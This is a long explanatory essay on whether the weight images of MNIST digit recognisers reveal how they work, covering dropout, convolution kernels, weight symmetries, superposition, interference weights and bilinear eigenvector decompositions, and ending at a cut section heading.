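The University of Washington's course page *Neural Networks* (2025) reports a longer run with 40 units. The run used early stopping, which sets aside some training images and ends training when accuracy on them stops improving. Accuracy on those images was 96.5% after 16 passes and still 96.5% after 23, when the user interrupted the run. Over the same seven passes, the average training error fell by about a third, from 0.066 to 0.044. The weights were thus still changing after accuracy had levelled off, so when training stops affects the picture more than the score. The finished network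 classified 96.6% of the test images correctly. Another network on the page, with two layers of 16 units, was trained for only five passes and reached 92.9%, and the software warned that training had not converged.

The most striking change in the pictures came from dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) omitted each hidden unit with a probability of one half every time the network saw a training image, so a unit could not rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes. They compared 100 randomly chosen first-layer weight images from a 784-500-500 network trained with dropout with 100 from one trained without it. The dropout images were simpler and looked like strokes, while the others were hard to interpret.

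Dropout also made the recognisers more accurate. The best earlier result for an ordinary network without special tricks was 160 errors on the 10,000 test images. Dropout in the hidden layers reduced this to about 130, and dropping 20% of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. Hinton and colleagues took the stroke-like pictures as confirmation that dropout produces better features, which lead to fewer errors. But the networks that produced these error counts were larger than the one pictured and also capped the size of each unit's incoming weights (a max-norm constraint), so the experiment doesn't show that the stroke-like features caused the improvement.

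*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gave a fuller account of the method. One of its experiments keeps the network architecture fixed at 784-1024-1024-2048-10 and varies only the regularisation. The results are now mainly of historical interest because convolutional networks make fewer errors.

| Regularisation | Test error |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.62% |
| Weight decay and a penalty that favours mostly inactive units | 1.55% |
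| Max-norm constraint | 1.35% |
| Dropout and weight decay | 1.25% |
| Dropout and max-norm constraint | 1.05% |

The weight images in the 2014 paper come from two autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input rather than to name the digit. One was trained with dropout and one without, and each had a single hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. The units trained with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in different places, while no unit trained without it seemed to detect anything meaningful by itself. Srivastava and colleagues report that the two autoencoders reproduced test images about equally well, which is the best evidence here that weights can look very different while performance stays much the same. They also found that dropout changed the units' activity, lowering the average activation from about 2.0 to 0.7 and leaving few units highly active at once.

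Dropout gives some reason to take a stroke in a unit's weights more seriously, because it favours units that are useful without depending on particular other units. It does not show that the network uses the stroke as a part of a digit. To test that, someone would have to remove the unit, or change the stroke in the input, and see which answers change.

The number of units probably matters as well, but the examples don't isolate its effect because the networks also differ in depth and training. ml4a's ten units gave recognisable shapes, 3Blue1Brown's first layer of 16 looked almost random, and the 500 units without dropout were hard to interpret. Larger networks are also harder to check, since nobody looks at every picture. Hinton and colleagues showed a random 100 of 500 units, while the largest dropout network in the 2014 paper, which had an error of 0.95%, had 8,192 units in each of its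 two hidden layers. Readers shown only the most stroke-like units from a network of that size would learn very little about the rest.

### Convolution kernels

Convolutional networks come closer to showing the hoped-for edge detectors. Because their first layer applies each kernel across the whole image, one picture shows the weights shared by a whole sheet of units. *Introducing convolutional networks*, an online textbook chapter from LibreTexts, shows twenty trained 5 by 5 kernels from an MNIST recogniser. Many have clear light and dark regions, more than one would expect from random numbers. Beyond that, according to the chapter, it is difficult to see what the kernels detect. They are not Gabor filters, the striped edge detectors that engineers traditionally designed for image recognition.

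Materials from two university courses make more confident claims about similar pictures. The University of Washington course uses a network with 32 kernels of 3 by 3 weights, which reached 99.1% accuracy, and its material says that the kernels act as edge detectors. A course page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, describes a network that reached 97.6% and says that each of its eight learned kernels responds to a different orientation or contrast.

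Random kernels are a useful check on such judgements. Yushita and Saitoh (2021), in *Deep Learning from the Basics*, show thirty 5 by 5 kernels side by side before and after training. Their colour scale runs from the smallest weight to the largest, so only the pattern of light and dark is informative.

Even the arrangement of weights can mislead in a very small kernel. We can call a 3 by 3 kernel edge-like if the three weights along one side are all positive and the three along the opposite side are all negative. If every sign is random, each of the four directions has a probability of 1 in 64, which makes 1 in 16 in total. We should therefore expect about two of 32 untrained kernels to be edge-like. For 5 by 5 kernels the same rule gives 1 in 256, so twenty random kernels would usually contain none.

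Adding up a kernel's weights is another way to check whether it detects edges. An edge detector should give the same weighted sum on a blank area as on an evenly inked one, so its weights should add up to about zero. The University of Washington page prints each weight on the picture, rounded to one decimal place, which is enough for a rough check. For example, a kernel with columns of −1s, 0s and 1s, in that order, adds up to zero and gives 3 where a dark area meets a bright one to its right.

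Edges in the kernels only modestly support the stroke-and-loop hypothesis. A 3 by 3 kernel covers nine pixels, so it has no room for a loop or even a long stroke. The designers built this restriction into the network. If short, local edges appeared in a fully connected network, training would have produced them without this restriction.

The first-layer pictures also cover much less of a convolutional network. In the University of Washington course's example, the first layer has 320 of the 34,826 weights and biases, or just under 1%, compared with about 97% for the first layer of 3Blue1Brown's network. Any assembly of edges into strokes and loops would have to happen in the later layers. The course describes those layers as much harder to draw and shows their activations on one digit instead.

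### A recogniser built from strokes on purpose

3Blue1Brown describes a thought experiment, "at once both fun and horrifying", of setting all 13,002 weights and biases by hand so that one layer picks up edges and the next picks up patterns. In November 2026, Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tried something very similar with GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. They asked it to write the weights of a 784-32-32-10 digit recogniser in a single reply. Astra had no tools and no access to the MNIST images, and every weight it did not set stayed at zero.

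Astra chose the same design in all three runs. The first layer had coarse ink detectors for regions, strokes, bars and the insides of loops. The second layer compared the detectors' activations with several variants of each digit that Astra had designed itself.

| Recogniser | Accuracy on upright digits |
|---|---|
| Written by Astra, run 1 | 55.7% |
| Written by Astra, run 2 | 47.2% |
| Written by Astra, run 3 | 46.0% |
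| Written by Astra, mean | 49.6% |
| Same shape, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

The networks recognised between 74 and 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17 to 23% of the 9s. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so the detectors carried information about the digits. Their overall accuracy was still well below the 82% that comes from comparing each image with the average digits.

Astra might have been reproducing a recogniser from its training data. To test this, Goworek and colleagues asked for networks that read digits rotated by 90 degrees. These networks averaged 49.4% on rotated digits, about the same as before, but scored only 18 to 22% on upright ones. A network written for upright digits scored 12% on rotated ones. Astra had therefore fitted the weights to the orientation in the request.

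The experiment shows that a network of this shape can contain stroke and loop detectors and that they can tell many digits apart, but not that the trained network works in the same way. The gap of 47 percentage points isn't evidence against the trained network using stroke detectors either, because Astra had to guess where people put their strokes, how thick they are and how much they vary, while training gets all of this from the images. A fairer test would start from Astra's detectors, let training adjust them, and see whether they were still recognisable once the network matched the trained network's accuracy.

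Astra's networks show what weights look like when someone designs each unit for a purpose. Only about 4% of the weights in its network for the video game Breakout are nonzero, while a network trained on games in the usual way uses nearly all of its weights. This difference is a reason not to expect a trained recogniser to divide neatly into parts.

### Making the deeper weights viewable

Loops and long strokes should appear in the second hidden layer, where the weights don't correspond to positions in the image. *Visualizing Weights* describes several ways to visualise such weights, developed on InceptionV1, a large convolutional network for recognising photographs.

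The simplest way to make the weights between hidden units readable is to label each unit with a picture. Researchers make the picture by feature visualisation, which searches for an input that makes the unit respond strongly. They then show the weights of a connection between the pictures of the two units it joins. In a convolutional network those weights form a small grid, which shows where one feature has to be relative to another. One unit for cars, for instance, responds to windows above wheels. 3Blue1Brown hoped for this kind of assembly from parts, although this example comes from a far larger network. The reading depends on the labels being right, and a single label is not enough for a unit that responds to several unrelated things.

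A second method reduces the number of pictures by factorising the weights, which means approximating a large table of weights with combinations of a few shared patterns, called factors. Suppose three units have incoming weights of (2, 4, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Two factors, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are enough to rebuild all three. The first unit's weights are twice the first factor, the second unit's are equal to the first factor, and the third unit's are three times the second factor. The researchers favour a version that keeps either the factors or their multipliers from being negative, but not both, so it can still represent negative weights. Two factors, one for fine texture and one for smoothness, largely accounted for the weights of six InceptionV1 units that respond to a border between fine texture and a smooth area, with the factors in different spatial arrangements.

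A factor may mix several features, and the network applies its non-linear functions to units rather than factors, which complicates the analysis. The researchers usually look at the largest weights instead, but they don't know how much of the network's behaviour depends on the many small ones.

The third method brings deeper weights back to the pixels by multiplying adjacent layers. In 3Blue1Brown's network, let w₁ to w₁₆ be the first-layer weight images, and let v₁ to v₁₆ be the weights from those units to one unit in the second layer. The expanded weights of the second-layer unit are

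e = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v₁₆w₁₆

Multiplying the second hidden layer's weights by the first layer's gives a 28 by 28 image for each of the second layer's sixteen units. Multiplying the output weights by this result gives ten more images, one for each output. If the hidden units applied no non-linear function, these ten images would be exact templates.

In InceptionV1, expanded weights sometimes revealed a simpler structure. One unit receives its strongest connections from five units that distinguish black and white from colour. Multiplying the weights through to the previous layer showed that these five units together detect the absence of colour in the centre.

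But expanded weights ignore the non-linear functions, so they can hide an input's effect completely. For example, two neighbouring pixels could feed two ReLU units without biases. Unit A has weights of +1 on pixel 1 and −1 on pixel 2, unit B has the opposite weights, and the output adds the two activations.

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
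| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output detects an edge between the pixels, whichever one is bright. Pixel 1 has two routes to the output. The route through A contributes 1 × 1 = +1, and the route through B contributes 1 × (−1) = −1, so the expanded weight is 0. The expanded weight for pixel 2 is also 0. The picture of the expanded weights is therefore blank, even though the two pixels completely determine the output.

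*Visualizing Weights* found the same effect in InceptionV1's boundary detectors. These units respond to a border between fine texture and a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on. Each combines units that respond to texture on one side with units that respond to texture on the other. Texture excites the detector through some of these units and inhibits it through others, and the two effects cancel out in the expanded weights. A handwriting recogniser could easily have the same structure, for example in a unit that responds to either side of a stroke.

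Expanded weights can also show an influence that doesn't exist. The earlier nine-pixel unit with a bias of −7 is never active, so no pixel can affect the output through it. But its weights are still included in the multiplication and could add a clear horizontal stroke to the expanded picture.

One remedy is to compute the gradient on particular inputs, which accounts for the units active on each. In the two-pixel example, the gradient for pixel 1 is +1 when only pixel 1 is bright and −1 when only pixel 2 is. Another remedy is to look for the largest gradient that any input can produce, which is +1 in this example and shows that pixel 1 matters. With many inputs, the researchers suggest factorising the gradients to find the main cases. All of these methods need more than a single fixed picture of the weights, and computing gradients on particular inputs also requires choosing inputs that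 cover each case.

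## Why networks that behave alike can have different weight images

A weight image is unique if every network with the same behaviour has the same image. The strictness of this condition depends on what counts as the same behaviour. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) calls two networks functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. The set could be all possible 28 by 28 images or only images of ordinary digits. People who compare recognisers usually require less, such as the same answers on the 10,000 test images or just the same accuracy.

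Two networks can give identical probabilities for every input and still have different digit templates. For example, adding the same image of a face to all ten templates leaves every probability unchanged. Subtracting the average template from each one removes this difference. Networks with hidden layers can differ in more ways, some of which are much harder to correct for.

### Reordering and rescaling the hidden units

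The units in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping units 3 and 7 in the first hidden layer of the 784-16-16-10 network, together with their biases and outgoing weights, leaves the same terms in every later sum. Sixteen units have 16! = 20,922,789,888,000 possible orders. The second hidden layer has just as many, so there are about 4.4 × 10²⁶ versions of the same network.

Reordering a network's units leaves the same sixteen pictures, but it makes networks harder to compare, because unit 3 in one need not correspond to unit 3 in another. Comparing units in numerical order could show large differences between two networks that are identical except for the order of their units. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe methods that match the units of separately trained networks before merging the networks.

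Rescaling changes the pictures themselves. The nine-pixel stroke detector, for example, has a bias of −3 and an outgoing weight of +2 to the score for 7. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 makes the bias −30 and the outgoing weight +0.2.

| | Original unit | Rescaled unit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the middle row | 2 | 20 |
| Other weights | −1 | −10 |
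| Bias | −3 | −30 |
| Activation on a middle stroke | 3 | 30 |
| Outgoing weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the score for 7 | 6 | 6 |

If a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by any positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by the same number, its contribution to the next layer stays the same for every input. This is because the unit's activation is proportional to its weighted sum when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Each unit can be scaled by a different number, so when a whole layer's weight images share one colour scale, any ReLU unit's image can be made the boldest or the faintest without changing what the network does.

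3Blue1Brown's network uses sigmoids, which don't allow this rescaling. A weighted sum of 3 gives an activation of 0.953, but a sum of 30 gives almost exactly 1, not ten times as much. We can instead reverse the sign of a sigmoid unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, then add each old outgoing weight to the bias of the unit it feeds. This leaves the network's output unchanged because the sigmoid of −z is 1 minus the sigmoid of z. With z = 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, the contribution is 2 × 0.953 = 1.91 before the change and −2 × 0.047 + 2 = 1.91 after it. In the unit's picture, red and blue swap places. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists a similar reversal for tanh, a function shaped like the sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1.

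### Mixing the units of a linear network

If the hidden units apply no non-linear function at all, the pictures are almost arbitrary. Let W₁ be the table of first-layer weights and W₂ the table of output weights. For any invertible matrix Q, meaning any way of mixing the units that can be undone,

W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) starts from this fact in its analysis of linear networks with one hidden layer. For example, suppose unit A has weights of 1 along the middle row of a nine-pixel image, unit B has weights of 1 down the middle column, and all other weights are 0. The output is 3A + B. Suppose we then replace the two units with their sum and their difference.

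| | First picture | Second picture | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | Horizontal stroke (A) | Vertical stroke (B) | 3A + B |
| Mixed network | Plus sign (A + B) | Horizontal stroke minus vertical stroke (A − B) | 2(A + B) + (A − B) |

On a horizontal stroke, A is 3 and B is 1, so the original output is 10. The mixed units have values of 4 and 2, so their output is also 2 × 4 + 2 = 10. The outputs agree for every image, but one viewer would conclude that the network detects strokes and another that it detects plus signs.

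A linear 784-16-10 network has even more freedom. Ten hidden units are enough to hold the ten digit templates, so the other six can have pictures of faces and outgoing weights of zero. If we then mix all sixteen units, using a lot of each face and a little of each template, all sixteen pictures look like faces. We choose new output weights that undo the mixing, so every score stays the same.

Mixing also occurs in trained networks. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, trained a linear 784-16-784 network to reproduce MNIST digits. Such a network learns the same 16-dimensional space as the first sixteen principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. But the weight images from Plaut's network looked entirely different from the principal components.

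A ReLU between the layers rules out most mixing of hidden units. If A is 3 and B is −3, two separate ReLU units output 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but a single unit that receives A + B outputs 0.

Braun and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's hidden layer can still change drastically while its predictions stay the same. They trained a 784-1024-10 network on MNIST, then searched for new weights that made the hidden activations on 1,024 training images, drawn as one grid, look like two elephants. The new weights left the predicted class of every training image unchanged, which is a looser standard than equal scores on all possible images. The elephants appear in the activations, not in the weight images.

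### Weights that ordinary digits never test

Weights on pixels that are blank in every image can take any value without changing a prediction on those images. Suppose two units are identical except that one has a weight of 0 on a corner pixel and the other has a weight of 50. On ordinary digits they have the same activation. If a scanner leaves a mark of brightness 0.1 in that corner, the second unit's weighted sum rises by 5. Training leaves such weights at their starting values, so networks from two training runs usually have different speckle in their weight images and may react differently to the same mark.

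Weights in the middle of the picture can be ambiguous too. If two neighbouring pixels always had the same brightness, only the sum of their weights would matter, so the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (50, −48) would all give the same result. Many combinations of MNIST pixels vary fairly little from image to image. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 153 of 784 directions account for 95% of the variance in the images. Ordinary digits therefore only weakly constrain many combinations of weights.

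Weights along directions that the training images don't use can matter a great deal on unusual images. Melamed and colleagues proved that if the training images leave enough directions unused, a small, well-chosen change in those directions can flip the answer of a two-class ReLU network. With 16 hidden units and 784 pixels, the proof requires about 5,860 unused directions, which is more than the number of pixels, so it doesn't cover a network like 3Blue1Brown's. The researchers also proved that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights make the network more robust to these changes.

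Braun and colleagues found similar evidence in recognisers trained on MNIST. They altered the first-layer weights only in directions that the training images never use. The error on clean test images did not rise, but random noise in the images reduced accuracy more than before.

### Bold pictures without influence

A unit can have a striking weight image and almost no effect on the answer. If its image is a perfect 7 but its outgoing weights are all 0.001, an activation of 30 adds only 0.03 to each score. Anyone could add such a unit to a recogniser, with any image, and no test of the recogniser's answers would reveal it.

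Checking for small outgoing weights does not catch every case:

- Two units with identical pictures and biases cancel out if their outgoing weights are +5 and −5.
- A unit with an outgoing weight of 3 to all ten outputs raises every score equally, which softmax ignores.
- The nine-pixel unit with a bias of −7 is never active, so it could have any picture whose positive weights add up to less than 7.

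Splitting a unit into two copies, each with half the original outgoing weights, makes the same picture appear twice without changing the network's output. A viewer who counts the units that detect a stroke may therefore learn nothing about how much the stroke matters.

### Superposition and interference weights

A person could make the changes described so far on purpose. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, can arise during training. It works best when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together.

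Five features can share two units if each feature has its own direction, like the five corners of a pentagon. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the two activations point in that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU turns these into outputs of 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest, which correctly identifies feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their outputs are both 0, and feature 2, which lies between them, has an output of 0.31 although it is absent.

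Neither unit represents any one feature, so each unit's weights are a blend of all five. This blend isn't unique, because turning the whole pentagon by any angle changes the weights of both units but none of the readings. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes a larger toy network, with 100 features in 20 units, in which superposition increases as the features become rarer.

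The unwanted values of 0.31 and −0.81 are examples of what researchers at the AI company Anthropic call interference weights. These weights between features are useless or even harmful, and exist only because the features share units. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies them in a network that had to reproduce 100 features through 20 hidden units. Multiplying the weights into and out of the hidden layer gives a "virtual" weight between every pair of features. To find the useful ones, the researchers removed each virtual weight and measured the change in error.

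They also trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder design, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a viewer couldn't separate them by picking the largest. The researchers describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) has since reproduced the main effects, and its best method for filtering out interference weights gave a lower error than the complete network.

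In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million virtual weights and measured their effectiveness (how much a weight changes the model's predictions) and helpfulness (how much the error rises when the weight is removed). The largest direct weight from the word fragment "IN" favoured "utions" as the next fragment. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, that weight could only make the predictions worse, but it was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

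Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the error by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy when it uses natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, compared with a training error of about 3.33 nats. Size was a much poorer guide to which weights could be removed, though the largest weights did make sense for a feature that responds to Chinese text. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so removing interference would still leave far too many weights to read one by one.

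These studies examined toy networks and a small language model, not handwriting recognisers. A first-layer weight image also shows weights on actual pixels rather than virtual weights between features. The closest counterpart to virtual weights in a digit recogniser is a picture of expanded weights that pass through a small hidden layer. Interference could plausibly add misleading patterns to that picture.

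### The argument from non-uniqueness

These cases support a general argument against explaining a recogniser with its weight images:

1. An explanation of a network's behaviour should not change when the behaviour does not.
2. Weight images can change when the behaviour does not.
3. A weight image alone therefore does not explain the behaviour.

The second premise follows from simple algebra. The first is more open to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it entirely, because networks that behave differently can also have the same weight image. For instance, the stroke detector has the same picture whether its outgoing weight raises or lowers the score for 7, so the picture alone can't explain either effect.

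Normalising the weights can remove much of the ambiguity. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) does this as a first step in comparing ReLU networks. For the stroke detector, we can divide the incoming weights and the bias by the length of the weight vector, √18 ≈ 4.24, and multiply the outgoing weight by the same number. If we normalise the version rescaled by 10 by its own length, both units have the same picture and an outgoing weight of 8.49. This outgoing weight is a better guide to the unit's influence than the boldness of the original picture.

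Linear networks need a different method. Plaut used singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, to recover close approximations of the sixteen principal components from the mixed weights, although seven had the opposite sign. Kunin and colleagues (2019) proved in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that this works when training includes a penalty on squared weights.

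Normalising may be enough to compare the weight images of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, if "the same behaviour" means equal scores on every possible input. According to results that Zhao and colleagues summarise, reordering and rescaling the hidden units are then the only ways to change the weights without changing the scores, apart from special cases such as two units that switch on at the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks are more likely to have other, hidden ways to do this.

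Normalising can't help when two networks agree only on the tested inputs. For example, the two-pixel edge detector from the expanded-weights example has units with weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A second network could give both units weights of (1, 1), with biases of 0 and −1, and subtract twice the second activation from the first.

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Edge detector | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
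| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The networks behave identically on images with only black and white pixels, yet no reordering or rescaling turns one set of weight pictures into the other. Their outputs differ whenever both pixels are grey.

Another fair objection is that training reaches only some of the equivalent networks. The weight images of an ordinary recogniser don't show faces or elephants. A penalty on squared weights, for example, favours one scale for each unit. The stroke detector's squared incoming and outgoing weights add up to 18 + 4 = 22. Rescaling by 10 raises the total to about 1,800, and the lowest total that any rescaling can give is about 17, when the incoming and outgoing sums are equal. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues,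 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights also fixes how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of inputs. When Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights of their MNIST recognisers, versions with rescaled, duplicated or useless extra units got worse faster than the networks that training had produced.

This makes the more extreme examples unlikely in practice, but it doesn't make the pictures unique. In a linear network, rotating the hidden units doesn't change a penalty on squared weights, so the penalty is the same for the strokes and for a suitably scaled version of the plus sign and its partner. Training can also reach different solutions to the same task. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU units on the four black-and-white cases in the table above and found six distinct solutions, in two families that compute different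 functions. On MNIST, the autoencoders trained with and without dropout reproduced digits about equally well, but only one had weight images that looked like strokes.

The most serious challenge is to the first premise. An explanation of how a network reaches its answers can rightly differ between networks that give the same answers. Two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods, and a description of one would be wrong for the other. Similarly, the edge detector responds to the difference between two pixels, while the second network responds to their total brightness, and their weight images correctly show this.

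This reply works for claims about mechanism, but only for some of the differences between pictures. Reordering or rescaling units does not change the mechanism, so a reading that depends on a unit's number or the boldness of its picture is still unreliable. Other differences reflect real differences in mechanism and can help predict behaviour that the usual tests miss, such as the response to grey pixels or to a mark in a corner. Such a prediction also requires the biases and the outgoing weights, and one can check it by running the network on an image of that kind.

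## Extracting features from the weights by matrix decomposition

Expanded weights ignore the non-linear functions between the layers, so they can completely hide a pixel's effect. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* by changing the network. Their digit recogniser is non-linear, but simple algebra turns its weights into pictures that can be used to calculate exactly the same scores as the network.

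### Why a ReLU layer resists reading

Because a ReLU unit switches on and off, the effect of one pixel depends on all the others. While the same units stay active, a network with one hidden layer is linear and has ten exact templates. But 16 units can be active or inactive in up to 65,536 combinations, each with its own ten templates, so no single set of pictures covers them all. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues write on their web page about the work, *Bilinear Decomposition*, that the only way to find a ReLU's output is to provide an input and see what happens.

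A bilinear unit has no such switch. It computes two weighted sums of the same input and multiplies them:

h = (a · x)(b · x)

Here a and b are the unit's two lists of weights. Each sum is linear, but their product h isn't, because doubling the brightness of the image makes h four times as large. The same formula holds for every image.

Many current language models use a similar layer, the gated linear unit, which applies a non-linear function to one of the two sums before multiplying. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the paper, suggested in 2023 that leaving this function out would make the layer easier to interpret. On MNIST, leaving it out reduces accuracy little or not at all. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, trained gated networks with different functions, five times each. The average accuracy was 97.8%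 for the bilinear version, 97.7% with ReLU, and 97.8% and 97.9% with two smoother functions.

### From pairs of pixels to pictures

Suppose the bilinear units read the pixels directly, and unit j has an outgoing weight vⱼ to the score for one digit. Without biases, the score is

z = v₁(a₁ · x)(b₁ · x) + v₂(a₂ · x)(b₂ · x) + …

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only products of two pixels, each with a fixed coefficient. We can collect the coefficients in a square table Q, which has one row and one column for each pixel. The entry in row r and column s is the sum over all units of vⱼ times the r-th weight in aⱼ times the s-th weight in bⱼ. The score is then

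z = sum over r and s of Q_rs x_r x_s = xᵀQx

Mathematicians call this a quadratic form. Pearce and his co-authors call Q an interaction matrix because each entry describes how a pair of inputs acts together. For 784 pixels, Q has 614,656 entries, far too many to read.

The order of the two pixels in a product doesn't matter, so only the sum of Q_rs and Q_sr affects the score. Replacing both entries with their average makes the matrix symmetric and changes nothing else. A symmetric matrix always has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If the eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on have length 1, and their eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the score becomes

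z = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector has one number per pixel, so we can draw it like a weight image. To get the network's score for the digit, we multiply each eigenvector by the input pixel by pixel, sum the products, square that sum and multiply it by the eigenvalue, then add the results for all the eigenvectors.

For example, a single bilinear unit with two pixels could have the weights a = (2, −1) and b = (1, −2), and an outgoing weight of 1. Its score is

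(2x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − 2x₂) = 2x₁² − 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

The table of coefficients has the rows (2, −4) and (−1, 2). Averaging −4 and −1 gives the symmetric matrix with rows (2, −2.5) and (−2.5, 2). Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1) gives (4.5, −4.5), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4.5. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (−0.5, −0.5), so the other eigenvalue is −0.5. Scaling both eigenvectors to length 1 turns the score into

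z = 2.25(x₁ − x₂)² − 0.25(x₁ + x₂)²

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

This unit detects an edge between the two pixels, whichever one is bright. The picture of its main eigenvector, one positive pixel beside one negative pixel, shows this correctly. Dropping the second term would change the scores to 0, 2.25, 2.25 and 0, and the unit would still detect edges well.

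### How to read an eigenvector picture

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. Squaring gives the same result for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a program can draw either pixel in blue and the other in red. The sign of the eigenvalue, which the picture doesn't include, determines whether the pattern raises or lowers the score.

Someone used to digit templates could easily misread an eigenvector picture. In a template with 3Blue1Brown's colours, ink on a red area lowers the score. In an eigenvector picture with a positive eigenvalue, ink on either the red or the blue area alone raises the score, but ink on both cancels out before the squaring, as in the last row of the table.

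The recogniser in Pearce et al. has one more layer, which first turns the 784 pixels into 512 weighted sums, called an embedding. The 512 bilinear units take these sums as input instead of the pixels (784-512-512-10). Each digit therefore has 512 eigenvectors, and multiplying them by the embedding weights turns them into 28 by 28 pictures. Together, the 5,120 pictures for all ten digits and their eigenvalues describe the recogniser completely.

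The decomposition also removes some of the ambiguity of ordinary weight images. Reordering the bilinear units doesn't change Q, and neither does multiplying a unit's first list of weights by 10 and dividing its second list by 10. As with templates, only the differences between digits affect the probabilities, so it is safer to compare two digits by subtracting one's matrix from the other's and decomposing the result. Mixing the 512 embedded values and undoing the mixing in the next layer can still change the pictures, because the eigenvectors are at right angles in the embedded space rather than in pixel space.

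### What the pictures show on MNIST

The most important pictures for the digit 5 look like strokes. According to Pearce and colleagues, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret but generally match signs that the digit isn't a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right where a 5 has its horizontal stroke. The largest positive eigenvalue is 0.14 and the most negative is −0.18. Most of the 512 eigenvalues are close to zero.

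For other digits, some eigenvectors match part of the digit and others match all of it. The first positive eigenvector for 2 matches the bottom of the digit, while the second positive eigenvector for 6 matches the entire digit. The first negative eigenvector for 4 covers an area where ink would probably turn the 4 into a 9.

Truncation keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, to test whether the few prominent pictures account for most of the network's accuracy. In an earlier paper on the method, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) used a network with 300 eigenvectors per digit. Keeping ten per digit, positive and negative together, lowered the accuracy by less than 1% and left a reader with 100 pictures to look at instead of 3,000.

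Truncation gives better evidence for strokes than a tidy first-layer weight image, because it connects the pictures to the network's answers. But it tests the pictures as a group, so it doesn't show that a particular picture works as the researchers' label for it suggests. In the earlier paper, for instance, the first positive eigenvector for 1 responded most strongly to three 4s. The researchers expected the first negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle, to cancel this out, so the first picture alone would give a poor idea of how the network recognises a 1.

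Pearce and his co-authors also used the pictures to explain individual answers. A badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well, but the network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for 6 and 8. The network misread a 2 as a 7 because its rather flat top stroke and rather steep slanted stroke matched the main eigenvector for 7 better than those for 2.

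### Consistency across training runs

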